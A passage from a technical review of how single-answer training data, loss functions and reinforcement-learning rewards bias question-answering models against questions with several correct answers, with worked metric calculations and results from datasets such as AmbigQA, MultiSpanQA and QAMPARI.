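# Dataset bias in question answering: single-answer training, questions with many answers, and whether debiasing helps

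## What question-answering systems learn from and how they are scored

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that builds systems to answer questions written in ordinary language. Researchers train these systems on large datasets that pair each question with a gold answer, the answer recorded as correct, and score them on questions outside the training set. Most of these datasets give one gold answer per question, but many ordinary questions have several. For example, Canada has two official languages, English and French, but a model trained only on single-answer examples may return just "English". This pattern of single answers is an example of dataset bias, a regularity that a model can pick up from the way people collected the data. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) still describes factual benchmarks as almost exclusively tests of a single answer.

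### Task formats

In extractive question answering, the system receives a question and a passage and answers by copying a span of text from the passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues presented in *SQuAD* (2016). Crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the shortest span that answered each question. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, the gold answer to a question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity", from a passage in which precipitation "falls under gravity".

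In open-domain question answering, the system is not given a passage and must find its own. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes a system with a retriever that picks five articles out of more than five million and a reader that extracts a span from them. To answer which US state has the motto "Live Free or Die", the retriever has to find a suitable article before the reader can extract "New Hampshire". Retrieval is harder when a question has several answers, because they may be on different pages. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark of questions like this, for example which players the Brooklyn Nets drafted.

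Multiple-choice questions come with a list of options, and generally exactly one is correct, so the number of answers is fixed in advance. In an example from *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020), the question is what photosynthesis produces that helps plants grow, the options are water, oxygen, protein and sugar, and the gold answer is sugar. In free-form question answering, the system composes the answer in its own words. In one example, the passage describes people who drink at Narcissus's spring and "grow dotingly enamored of themselves", and the gold answer is "fall in love with themselves". Chatbots mostly work in this format, often without a passage.

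These labels overlap. The system of Chen and colleagues, for example, is both open-domain and extractive. In their dataset survey, *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021) treat the form of the answer and the evidence available to the system as separate dimensions.

### One answer, several answers or none

A dataset may give a question two gold strings for different reasons, and what the system should return depends on the reason.

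Two answer strings may be different forms of the same answer. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) mentions "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan". Either is complete, and a system that returns both has still given one answer. Much the same is true of answers that differ in detail. For example, "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all true answers to "Where is the Colosseum?"

The complete answer to a multi-answer question is a set of two or more distinct items. *MultiSpanQA* (Li, Vasardani and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of which countries the Danube flows through. The passage names ten, but the annotators of Natural Questions, the dataset of real Google queries from which *MultiSpanQA* takes its questions, had marked only nine. Even a gold set, the reference answers used for scoring, can therefore be incomplete, and a system that correctly gives the missing tenth country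 is then marked wrong for it.

An ambiguous question has more than one reading, and the readings have different answers. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi or Atlanta, depending on which Georgia the asker means. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classify a question as ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under a single interpretation. "What are the official languages of Canada?" has two answers but is unambiguous, because English and French can both be official languages.

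The distinction matters because AmbigQA, which has become a common test of whether systems return several answers, mixes different kinds of question. Min and colleagues asked annotators to find every plausible answer to a question and to rewrite the question to fit each one. When the first Harry Potter film "came out" is clearly ambiguous, because it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. But Lee and colleagues found 206 questions in the dataset that earlier work had flagged as ambiguous and that their test classes as unambiguous. One asked for the location of a pine tree, and its "different" answers were a peak, a state and a country. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) also reports that some questions labelled ambiguous support only one answer as originally worded, and that the extra answers appear only when someone changes the question.

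The number of answer strings sometimes reflects only how annotators marked the text. *How Many Answers Should I Give?* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage about a transit company that offers "scheduled, fixed-route regional and commuter bus service". The single answer "scheduled bus service" does not appear there as an unbroken string, so an annotator has to mark two spans. An annotator can also mark "English and French" as one span, even though it contains two answers.

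Li and colleagues sorted by hand the 6,536 entries in their dataset that had more than one answer span. In 82.6% of them, the spans formed a complete answer only when taken together. In 9.6%, each span was correct in its own context. For example, the Toyota Matrix left the US market in 2013 and the Canadian market in 2014. In another 4.5%, the spans described the same thing twice. Most of the rest were two-part questions, such as when a battle took place and how it ended. Even trained annotators sometimes disagreed over whether an entry belonged in the first or second group, so the line between multi-answer and ambiguous questions is somewhat unclear in practice.

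Last, a question may have no answer in the passage, in which case the system should abstain. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added over 50,000 such questions to the Stanford dataset. Crowdworkers wrote them to resemble answerable ones. A strong system scored 86% on the original dataset but 66% on the extended one, an early sign of how much a score can depend on every question having an answer.

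The wording of a question does not always show how many answers it has. "What's Canada's official language?" is in the singular but has two answers. Zhang and colleagues annotated 6,857 questions from three datasets and judged that a reader could work out the number of answers from the question alone in 61.7% of them, as with "the two official languages of Puerto Rico". The share was far lower for MultiSpanQA, where 75.9% of the questions required a look at the passage. Its questions are real search queries, and people who are searching usually don't know how many answers to expect.

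### Distributions, support and cues

Zhang and colleagues pair the question about Canada with a passage that lists English and French as the official languages of the Government of Canada.

A training distribution gives the probability that each combination of passage, question and gold answer appears in the training data, and a test distribution does the same for the test data. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution otherwise. The support of a distribution is the set of cases with a probability above zero. Suppose a dataset records only one answer to each question, such as "English" for the question about Canada's languages. The Canadian question with the gold set {English, French} is then outside the support, as is any other question with two or more gold answers. Collecting more data from the same source will never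 add these cases, as it eventually would if they were only rare.

A cue is a feature that predicts the answer in a dataset but is not what the task is about. Papers also call it a "shortcut" or "spurious feature". In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) examine three cues in extractive question answering: the answer is in the first sentence, it is in the sentence most similar to the question, or it is the only phrase of the right type in the passage. If the gold answer in training passages about countries were nearly always the first language mentioned, a model could ignore the question and copy that language. For the Canadian passage, it would answer "English", which matches the gold answer. This makes the entry a biased example, one that the cue alone answers correctly. A passage that mentioned Cree before the official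 languages would be a counterexample, because the cue would wrongly give "Cree".

Whether an entry is biased or a counterexample depends on the cue. Shinoda and colleagues wrote a fixed rule for each cue to split a dataset into the two kinds. Under their rule for phrase type, a passage with two named entities of the answer's type is a counterexample, because type alone does not identify the answer. The Canadian passage contains two languages, so it is a counterexample for the phrase-type cue but a biased example for the first-language cue.

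The rule "return one item and stop" can be viewed in the same way. In a dataset with single gold answers, it always gives the right number of answers, and no example contradicts it until someone records a set such as {English, French}. Unlike position and word overlap, which are properties of the passage and question, this is a regularity in the answers, so a model can learn it without attending to any particular feature of the input. Experiments on position or word overlap are therefore evidence about single-answer training only by analogy.

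### Scoring

Exact match is the simplest measure. Rajpurkar and colleagues define it for the Stanford dataset as the percentage of predictions that exactly match any one of the gold answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. For the development and test questions, they collected at least two additional answers from other crowdworkers, which sensibly allows for differences in wording. People reach only 77.0% on the test set by this measure, mostly because one person includes a non-essential phrase and another leaves it out ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). The measure is a problem when the gold answers are distinct items, because a system that outputs only "English" gets full credit when the list is "English" and "French".

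Set F1 compares the whole set of returned items with the whole gold set. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, recall is the share of gold items that the system returned, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that returns only "English" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Returning only one correct item out of *n* gives an F1 of 2/(*n* + 1). If the gold list of drafted players has 13 names and the system returns only one of them, F1 falls to 0.14.

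Exact set match is stricter. It gives 1 if the returned set equals the gold set and 0 otherwise. The table applies each measure to a few possible outputs. In its third column, exact match gives credit if the system's entire output, taken as a single string, matches any one gold string.

| Gold set | System returns | Exact match, any gold answer | Precision | Recall | Set F1 | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
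| English, French | English | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| English, French | English, French | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English, French | English, German | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| English, French | English, French, German | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 13 players | one of the 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0 |

If any accepted answer earns full credit, the first and last rows both get perfect scores, although one system found half of the expected answers and the other found a thirteenth. The second row gives the complete answer, "English and French", but scores zero because it matches neither gold string. A more lenient test that accepts any output containing a gold string would pass it, but would also pass "English" alone. Neither test gives extra credit for finding the second language.

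The Stanford dataset's other measure is also called F1, which makes it easy to confuse with set F1. It treats the prediction and the gold answer as bags of words, computes precision and recall over the words, and keeps the best result across the gold answers. Against the same two-string list, the incomplete answer again scores higher than the complete one. "English" scores 1, while "English and French" scores 0.5 because the best-matching gold answer contains only one of its three words.

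A middling F1 score can come from different errors, so it helps to look at precision and recall separately. Suppose a question has two correct answers, one of which is "English". A system that returns only "English" is correct but incomplete, while one that returns "English, German" gives the right number of answers but gets one wrong. High precision with low recall is typical of count bias, a model's tendency to return fewer answers than are correct, but a model that hasn't learned the other answers and avoids guessing would produce the same pattern.

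Published set scores are not always comparable, even when they have the same name. Min and colleagues compute F1 for each question and accept any spelling listed for each gold item. Their formula credits every returned string separately, so it assumes that the system has not listed the same item under two names. Li and colleagues instead pool the correct, wrong and missing spans from all questions before computing the score, which gives long lists more weight. If a test contains only the Canadian question and the one with 13 players, and a system returns a single correct item for each, the average of the per-question scores is 0.40 and the pooled score is 0.24. Li and colleagues also report a partial-match score based on the longest string shared by a prediction and a gold span. They represent "no answer" by a virtual span so that a correct abstention counts as a match.

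Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran object to exact match on lists because a single invented entry, or "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", makes the whole answer count as wrong. Their measure splits the output into items and pairs these one-to-one with the gold items to maximize the overlap in wording. A language model then judges each pair separately, and any unpaired item in the output counts as wrong. The items are paired first because a judge that receives the entire list at once tends to accept it when most of the entries look plausible. An item-by-item score is better for measuring count bias, because exact set match gives a list with one omission the same score as a list with twelve.

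The remaining questions are how training on single gold answers affects a model when the complete answer is a set, and whether robustness methods, which are training procedures designed to stop models from relying on cues, can undo that effect.

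## How training data, loss and reward come to assume one answer

The assumption that a question has one answer can enter through the training data, the loss that compares a model's output with the gold answer, and the reward in reinforcement learning. Correcting one leaves the others in place. For example, a dataset that lists every correct answer is of limited use if the model can only return a single span.

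### Questions written to fit one answer

Because the Stanford dataset's crowdworkers had the paragraph in front of them, they could word a question about a list so that only one item fitted. The precipitation passage lists six main forms, and the question asks for one besides drizzle, rain, sleet, snow and hail, which leaves only "graupel". Another passage lists a university's current faculty, and the question asks for the Shakespeare scholar among them.

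This didn't always work. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 development questions by hand and put 6.1% in a category for questions that had no unique answer or whose recorded answer they disputed. In their example, the question is about "the main goal" of criminal punishment, but the passage only calls crime control "a major goal". The category covers both problems, so the share they judged to have no unique answer is at most 6.1%. In the training set, even questions without a unique answer have only one gold answer.

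*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions, most of which require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers had to use complete entity names, which made most questions unambiguous. The question types narrow the answer further. In a hand-checked sample of 100 development and test questions, 27% were comparisons, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Another 15% identified the answer by several properties at once. For example, one paragraph mentions John Milner, Dave Parker and Rod Scurry as current or former Pittsburgh Pirates, so a question about the team's players would have at least three answers. But the question is which former member had the nickname "The Cobra", and only Parker fits. Yang and colleagues note that such questions can be solved by finding everything that satisfies each property and taking the intersection.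 A system may therefore have to work with sets along the way, but it outputs only one item.

Some list answers remain in single-answer datasets because the whole list fits into one span. One HotpotQA question asks which other towns merged into the ward of Yodobashi, and the passage names Okubo, Totsuka and Ochiai next to each other. A model can copy that string without learning to look for more answers elsewhere.

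### Natural Questions and its open-domain version

The questions in Natural Questions are search queries, which nobody worded to fit a known answer. Annotators could mark several short answers on a given Wikipedia page, or none. The open-domain version, NQ-open, keeps only the questions for which at least one annotator gave a short answer. This filter doesn't remove questions with several answers.

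The single-answer assumption comes in mainly through exact-match scoring. One NQ-open question is what award Leonardo DiCaprio won for *The Revenant*, and the recorded answers are a BAFTA, an Academy Award and a Golden Globe. He won all three, but exact match gives full credit for "BAFTA Award" alone.

Most entries don't have a list like this. Each training and development question had one annotator, while each test question had five. Min and colleagues count an average of 1.2 unique reference answers per question in the development set and 1.8 in the test set. A leading system of the time scored 41.5% on the test set when any recorded answer counted, but 29.8% when only the first did. Pairs of test annotators gave the same string only 49.2% of the time. Min and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguous questions, although different wordings of the same answer also lower the figure.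 Either way, the gold answer to a training question depends a good deal on which annotator saw it.

### How many questions have more than one answer

For AmbigQA, Min and colleagues re-annotated 14,042 NQ-open questions. They gave workers a search box for English Wikipedia instead of a preselected page. Two workers independently annotated each development and test question, and a third reviewed their answers unless they matched exactly. One worker annotated each training question, without review. The table gives the resulting number of answers per question.

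| Part of the dataset | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

About half of the development questions and 56% of the test questions have at least two answers. The share in the training set is lower, presumably because a single worker misses more answers. Two workers often found different answers to the same development question, and scoring one worker's answers against the other's gives a set F1 of only 60.8%. The higher share in the test set probably reflects how NQ-open was filtered. If each annotator has a 50% chance of finding an answer, a question has a 50% chance of being kept with one annotator but a 97% chance with five, so the test set contains more difficult questions.

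Because AmbigQA mixes ambiguous questions with multi-answer ones, these figures don't give the share of multi-answer questions. In a sample of 100 development examples, 39% involved uncertainty about which event the question meant and 23% about which person or thing. For example, a question about Clay Matthews's career sacks in American football could mean Clay Matthews Jr. or Clay Matthews III, whose totals differ. Another 13% depended on the date. For questions about the "new" season of a series, workers had instructions to cover up to three recent seasons, which partly determined the number of answers. Even so, the figures are good evidence that one gold answer often omits something the asker might have wanted.

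### Adding other names for the gold answer

A simpler problem with single gold answers is that a system can give the right answer under the wrong name. In an example from Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, a system names Apple's chief executive as "Tim Cook" and gets no credit because the gold answer is "Timothy Donald Cook". They looked up gold answers in Freebase, a large database of facts about entities, and added the aliases listed there. (For TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, they used aliases from Wikipedia.)

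The average number of accepted strings per Natural Questions item rose from 1.74 to 13.04. Without any retraining, exact match rose from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions, from 49.9% to 54.7% on TriviaQA and from 18.9% to 19.6% on an open-domain version of the Stanford dataset. Si and colleagues checked 50 newly accepted predictions from each dataset and judged 48, 50 and 47 of them correct, respectively.

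Training with the aliases raised scores against the original gold answers by 0.9 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 on TriviaQA, but lowered them by 0.6 on the Stanford dataset, where 16 of 50 sampled additions to the training data were wrong. One question asks for the nickname of Everton football club. The gold answer is "the people's club", but the database listed "Everton F. C." as an alias.

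None of this supplies missing answers. A search for other names for "English" may find "English language", but it won't find "French". Aliases can also let an incomplete answer count as correct. For the question of who sang "Tell Me Something Good", the gold answer is "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the expanded list also includes "Rufus". Si and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether "Rufus" alone was enough, since Chaka Khan was a member of the band.

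### Recent tests still select for unique answers

Multiple-choice tests usually avoid the problem by offering only one correct option, but it returns when evaluators remove the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) removed them from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two benchmarks of difficult exam-style questions. Models answered in their own words, and a second language model compared each response with the reference answer.

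Many of the questions were too vague without their answer options or had several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore reported results only for the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that two annotators both rated as specific enough and having a unique answer. The filtering removed more than half of the data and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions, which more often have unique answers. They say their results don't apply to questions with several correct answers, and they recommend lists of reference answers for those.

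Other benchmarks apply the same restriction when the questions are written. Chandak and colleagues note that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and BrowseComp, a test of web research, were designed to use questions with "single, indisputable, short answers". This makes grading much easier, but such tests don't penalize a model that always stops after one answer.

### The loss of an extractive model

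An extractive model scores each word in the passage twice, as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer. A softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1, is then applied to each set of scores. If *s*ᵢ is the start score of word *i* and *e*ⱼ is the end score of word *j*, then:

P_start(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

P_end(*j*) = exp(*e*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ)

P(*i*, *j*) = P_start(*i*) × P_end(*j*)

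The last line gives the probability of the span from word *i* to word *j*. These probabilities sum to 1 over all pairs of words, so one span can gain probability only if others lose it.

With a single gold span from *i\** to *j\**, the training loss is −log P_start(*i\**) − log P_end(*j\**). Its derivative with respect to the start score of any other word *k* is P_start(*k*). Gradient descent therefore pushes down the score of every other starting word, most strongly for those with the highest probability. The loss treats a correct but unrecorded answer exactly like a wrong one. If the gold answer is "English" and the model also gives "French" a high probability, training pushes the score of "French" down strongly, even if "French" is also correct.

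The same thing can happen between passages. The reader that Si and colleagues used has a third softmax for choosing a passage, and trains on one passage that contains a gold string and 23 that don't. If the gold answer is "English", a passage that mentions only French as an official language can be one of the 23 negative examples. Repeated mentions of the gold string within the chosen passage don't compete, because the loss adds their probabilities.

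Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into an output, limits the model to one answer even if training has not. The HotpotQA baseline first predicts whether the answer is "yes", "no" or a span. If it is a span, the baseline returns the most probable one. Suppose a passage contains the words "English and French", and the start and end probabilities are each 0.5 on "English" and 0.5 on "French". The spans "English", "French" and "English and French" then each have a probability of 0.25. The decoder discards the remaining pair, which ends before it starts, and returns one of the three tied spans. That span could be the complete answer, but only because the two languages are next to each other. If they were in different sentences, a span that covered both would include all the text in between.

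One way around this is to return every span whose probability exceeds a threshold. Min and colleagues found this surprisingly effective, even though the probabilities must still sum to 1, which limits how many spans can pass. With a threshold of 0.1, fewer than ten can pass, so a system could never return all 13 players from a team's draft list. Lowering the threshold would allow all 13 but also let in more wrong answers to other questions.

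A generative model's structure doesn't limit it to one answer, since it can write "English and French" as one string. But it chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) through a softmax, and one of the options is to stop. If every training answer ends after one item, minimizing the loss raises the probability of stopping there and lowers that of continuing with "and".

### The reward in reinforcement learning

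In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe a standard reward for questions with checkable answers: 1 if the output matches the reference and 0 otherwise. They note that maximizing the average reward can lead a model to put much of its probability on a single output.

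A short calculation shows why. For a given question, let *q*(*a*) be the probability that annotators record answer *a*, and let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives it. The model earns a reward when the two agree, so:

expected reward = Σₐ *p*(*a*) *q*(*a*)

This is a weighted average of the values of *q*, with the model's probabilities as the weights. It can't exceed the largest *q*, and it reaches that value when the model always gives the commonest answer. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on recorded answers, behaves differently:

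cross-entropy = −Σₐ *q*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) = H(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

Here H(*q*) is the entropy of the annotators' answers, which the model can't change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p* is from *q*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so cross-entropy is lowest when *p* = *q*.

Suppose annotators record "English" with probability 0.6 and "French" with probability 0.4, and the model answers "English" with probability *p* and "French" otherwise. The expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. The cross-entropy is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where its derivative, −0.6/*p* + 0.4/(1 − *p*), is zero.

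| Probability of "English" | Expected reward | Cross-entropy (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 1.848 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | infinite |

A model at the cross-entropy optimum gives one answer per sample, but five samples will include both languages about 91% of the time. A model at the reward optimum never answers "French", however many samples one takes.

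The split between 0.6 and 0.4 matters when a model has to generalize across questions, even though each training question usually has one recorded answer. Annotators might record the more widely spoken language for 60% of questions about bilingual countries, and a model that can't predict the exceptions minimizes cross-entropy by giving that language a probability of 0.6. If the model memorized the recorded answer to each question instead, *q* would be 1 for that answer and both objectives would favour giving it every time.

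In practice, training may stop before the model reaches the extreme. Many methods also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which weakens the preference for the most common answer but doesn't remove it. If the starting probabilities are *p*₀ and the penalty is β times KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀), the best *p*(*a*) is proportional to *p*₀(*a*) exp(*q*(*a*)/β). With starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the optimal probability of "English" is about 0.65 when β = 1 and 0.92 when β = 0.1.

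Concentrating on one answer is sometimes reasonable. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with abdominal pain and fever. A doctor may be unsure whether the cause is appendicitis or a kidney stone, but may also order both a blood count and a urine test, and both tests are appropriate. Recorded answers could split 60–40 over either the diagnosis or the tests. When only one answer is true and the majority is usually right, always giving the most common answer is the most accurate policy. When both answers are correct, that policy leaves one out, and the reward doesn't reflect which case applies.

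If annotators only ever record one language, the complete answer, "English and French", scores lowest, with a *q* of zero under exact match. Moving 0.1 of the model's probability from "English" to "English and French" therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.06.

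## Reading and retrieval systems tested on questions with many answers

An experiment to isolate the effect of single-answer training would train the same model twice on the same questions, once with one gold answer per question and once with the complete answer sets, and then test both versions on multi-answer questions. The main studies from 2019 to 2023 didn't quite do this. They fine-tuned pretrained language models, mostly with under a billion parameters, and their comparisons usually changed something else too, such as the output format or the retriever.

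### Models that return only one span

DROP is a dataset of questions that often require counting, comparison or arithmetic over a passage, and some of its answers are sets of separate spans. For example, the answer to a question about who received over 50% of the vote in a county is Barack Obama and George W. Bush. In *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions*, Segal, Efrat and colleagues (2019) compared a standard single-span model with a tagger, which labels every word in the passage as part of an answer or not. The tagger applies a separate softmax to each word, so one answer's probability can rise without lowering another's. It returns each unbroken run of answer words as a span.

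DROP records answers as strings without their positions, so the training data doesn't show which mention of a repeated string is the answer. The passage about the county mentions Obama twice, first with 48.4% of the vote in 2012 and then with 50.5% in 2008, and only the second mention answers the question. Segal and colleagues therefore accept any labelling that marks each answer string at least once, and use the sum of the probabilities of all such labellings in the loss.

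Both models use the same encoder, the pretrained part that turns text into vectors. The table gives the share of development questions each model answered exactly right. Quoref is a dataset of questions that require working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing.

| Model | DROP, several spans | DROP, one span | Quoref, several spans | Quoref, one span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-span | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
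| Tagger | 56.8 | 82.1 | 59.3 | 81.4 |

The single-span model's zeros follow from its output format, so different training data would not change them. The results on questions with one span are more informative, because the tagger does as well there as the single-span model, so being able to return several spans does not reduce its accuracy. The problem is easy to miss in an overall score because questions with one span outnumber the others by seven to one in DROP and ten to one in Quoref. The single-span model still answered 70.6% and 73.9% of all span questions correctly, respectively.

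Li and colleagues found a similar gap on MultiSpanQA, where every question has at least two gold spans. They adapted the training data for single-span models in two ways. One version marked everything from the start of the first answer to the end of the last as a single span. The other made a copy of the question for each answer, so that every training example had exactly one gold span. They also tried a threshold that let the models return several spans. These are the test scores, pooled over all questions:

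| Model | Precision | Recall | Exact-match F1 | Partial-match F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long span | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| One copy per answer | 15.9 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 53.0 |
| One copy per answer, with threshold | 16.2 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 67.6 |
| Tagger | 52.5 | 61.1 | 56.5 | 75.2 |
| Tagger with count prediction | 58.1 | 60.5 | 59.3 | 76.3 |

The version with copies resembles single-answer training, but the model is still trained on every answer to a question across the copies. Its pooled F1 was only 8.2, because just 16% of the spans it returned were exact matches. Missing answers alone also can't explain a score this low, since the questions have about 2.9 answers on average and a system that returned one correct answer to each would score about 51.

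Part of the reason is probably that scoring starts and ends independently produces ties. With three answers, a model that fits the copies perfectly gives six spans the same top score, and three of them run from the start of one answer to the end of a later one. The gap between the single-span models and the tagger is therefore mostly due to output format.

Comparing the taggers gives a better hint about the effect of training data. The MultiSpanQA tagger, trained only on questions with several answer spans, returned too many spans, 1.17 per gold span (pooled recall divided by precision). Segal and colleagues' tagger, trained mostly on questions with one span, tended to return too few. This fits the idea that models learn from their training data how many answers to give, but the two studies also used different encoders and passages. A tagger can also return too many spans by splitting one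 answer in two, which Segal and colleagues list among their model's main errors.

Li and colleagues also built an expanded dataset of 19,608 examples by adding similar numbers of single-answer and unanswerable questions. On the development set, the model returned 1.29 spans per gold span when there was one gold span, 1.18 when there were two or three, and 0.87 when there were more than seven. It therefore gave too many answers to single-answer questions and too few to those with the longest lists. However, its F1 was highest on the longest lists, at 76.7, compared with 39.4 for single spans. Li and colleagues think this is because long answers are usually plain lists of similar items. Having more answers doesn't necessarily make a question harder if they are all in one sentence.

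### How a model can tell how many answers to give

A model trained on both single-answer and multi-answer questions has to determine which kind it has been given. When a question's wording determines the number of answers, Zhang and colleagues also record whether it contains clue words that indicate that number. These can be numerals ("which two players"), ordinals ("the first touchdown"), comparatives and superlatives ("the largest pizza chain"), alternatives joined by "or", or other words with a number in their meaning, such as "trio". A question can also determine the number without a clue word. For example, a question asking which team won a given Super Bowl has one answer because only one team can win.

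The way people wrote the questions strongly affects these counts. About 70% of the DROP questions and 68% of the Quoref questions contain clue words, compared with 9% in MultiSpanQA. DROP's crowdworkers were told to write questions that needed reasoning, and many wrote comparisons between two options. In Quoref, 92% of the questions with clue words fall into the "other" group, mostly because they begin with phrases like "what is the name of the person who".

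Most of these words point to a single answer. When Zhang and colleagues' counts for the three datasets are added up, 93% of the questions with clue words have one answer. Cardinal numbers are the exception, since 242 of the 247 questions that contain one have several answers. For 77% of all multi-answer questions, the passage is needed to determine how many answers there are. A model can therefore learn from a question's wording when to stop at one answer, but the wording much less often shows that there are more. Using clue words is legitimate, unlike relying on an answer's position, because they are part of the question's meaning.

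Zhang and colleagues then compared four designs:

- A tagger labels every word, as in Segal and colleagues' system.
- A count-first model predicts the number of answers, *k*, and returns the *k* best spans that don't overlap.
- An iterative model extracts one answer, adds "except" and that answer to the question, and repeats until it predicts that there are no more.
- A generative model writes all the answers as one string, separated by semicolons.

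They trained each design on each dataset. The table shows partial-match F1, grouped by whether the passage or the question determines the number of answers. The scores include single-answer questions.

| Design | DROP, passage | DROP, question | Quoref, passage | Quoref, question | MultiSpanQA, passage | MultiSpanQA, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger | 74.6 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
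| Count-first | 72.4 | 77.5 | 69.5 | 81.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Iterative | 73.5 | 77.6 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Generative | 72.2 | 74.8 | 66.3 | 77.4 | 80.6 | 78.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the iterative design is good at questions that depend on the passage, but the evidence is fairly weak. On these questions, the iterative design leads the tagger by less than one point on Quoref and MultiSpanQA and trails it on DROP. Its lead on MultiSpanQA is larger for questions whose wording gives the number of answers, so the dataset seems to matter at least as much as the type of question. The generative model's lower scores are also hard to attribute to its design, because it used a different pretrained model from the other three.

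The iterative results do show that a component that extracts one span at a time can handle several answers if its training includes later answers and a signal to stop. Wrong counts hurt the count-first model. On MultiSpanQA, it returned only 0.84 spans per gold span and had the lowest exact-match F1, 50.2 against 67.1 for the iterative model. The generative model scored even lower when given a count from a separate classifier, with its exact-match F1 falling from 64.0 to 39.7. When it wrote its own count before the answers, its score rose slightly to 64.9. All of these models trained on at least some multi-answer questions, so the results compare ways to represent several answers once the data contain them.

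### When the answers are on different pages

In open-domain question answering, a system can also miss answers because the retriever never finds them. This is a serious problem on QAMPARI, a benchmark by Amouyal and colleagues in which every question has at least five answers. The average number of answers is 13, and the median in the development and test sets is 7.

Amouyal and colleagues generated most of the questions from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as relations between entities. A simple question applies one relation, such as who received a given award. Others intersect two sets (films that Clint Eastwood both produced and directed) or chain two relations (the directors of films that Eric Newman produced). The researchers automatically searched Wikipedia for sentences that supported each answer and removed false matches with a language model trained to judge whether one text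 implies another. Crowdworkers then checked 30,259 answers for the development and test questions, confirmed 96.6% of them and rewrote the questions in natural English. The dataset has 61,911 training questions and 1,000 each for development and testing.

The baselines combine two retrievers with two readers. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while DPR compares learned vectors. One reader reads 200 passages separately, outputs an answer or "Not Relevant" for each, and pools the answers. The other, Fusion-in-Decoder, processes 50 passages together and writes a list of answers.

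The separate reader with DPR had the best F1 on the test set, 32.8. The same reader with BM25, trained on both QAMPARI and Natural Questions, returned at least 80% of the gold answers for 31.2% of the test questions, the highest share of any system. Its F1 was slightly lower, at 30.5, because it also returned more wrong answers.

Retrieval explains much of this. BM25's top 50 passages mentioned 46.6% of the gold answers, and its top 200 mentioned only 61.0%. Amouyal and colleagues retested the readers on the development set with only the passages known to contain the evidence. The table compares these results with those from BM25 passages, for readers trained on both datasets.

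| Reader | Recall with BM25 | Recall with evidence passages | F1 with BM25 | F1 with evidence passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 43.7 | 71.5 | 28.9 | 62.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 23.9 | 47.5 | 26.3 | 51.2 |

Fusion-in-Decoder missed more than half of the answers even when given the right passages. It had been trained on complete answer lists, so single-answer training can't fully explain the misses. The separate reader found 24 points more of the answers in the same passages, which suggests that processing many passages at once and generating one long list is difficult in itself.

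Some of the apparent errors were also correct answers missing from the gold set. One of the researchers spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 test questions looking for more answers, and found at least one for 70% of them. Counting these answers as correct raised precision by about five or six points. Recall changed less, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

### Related questions with different conditions

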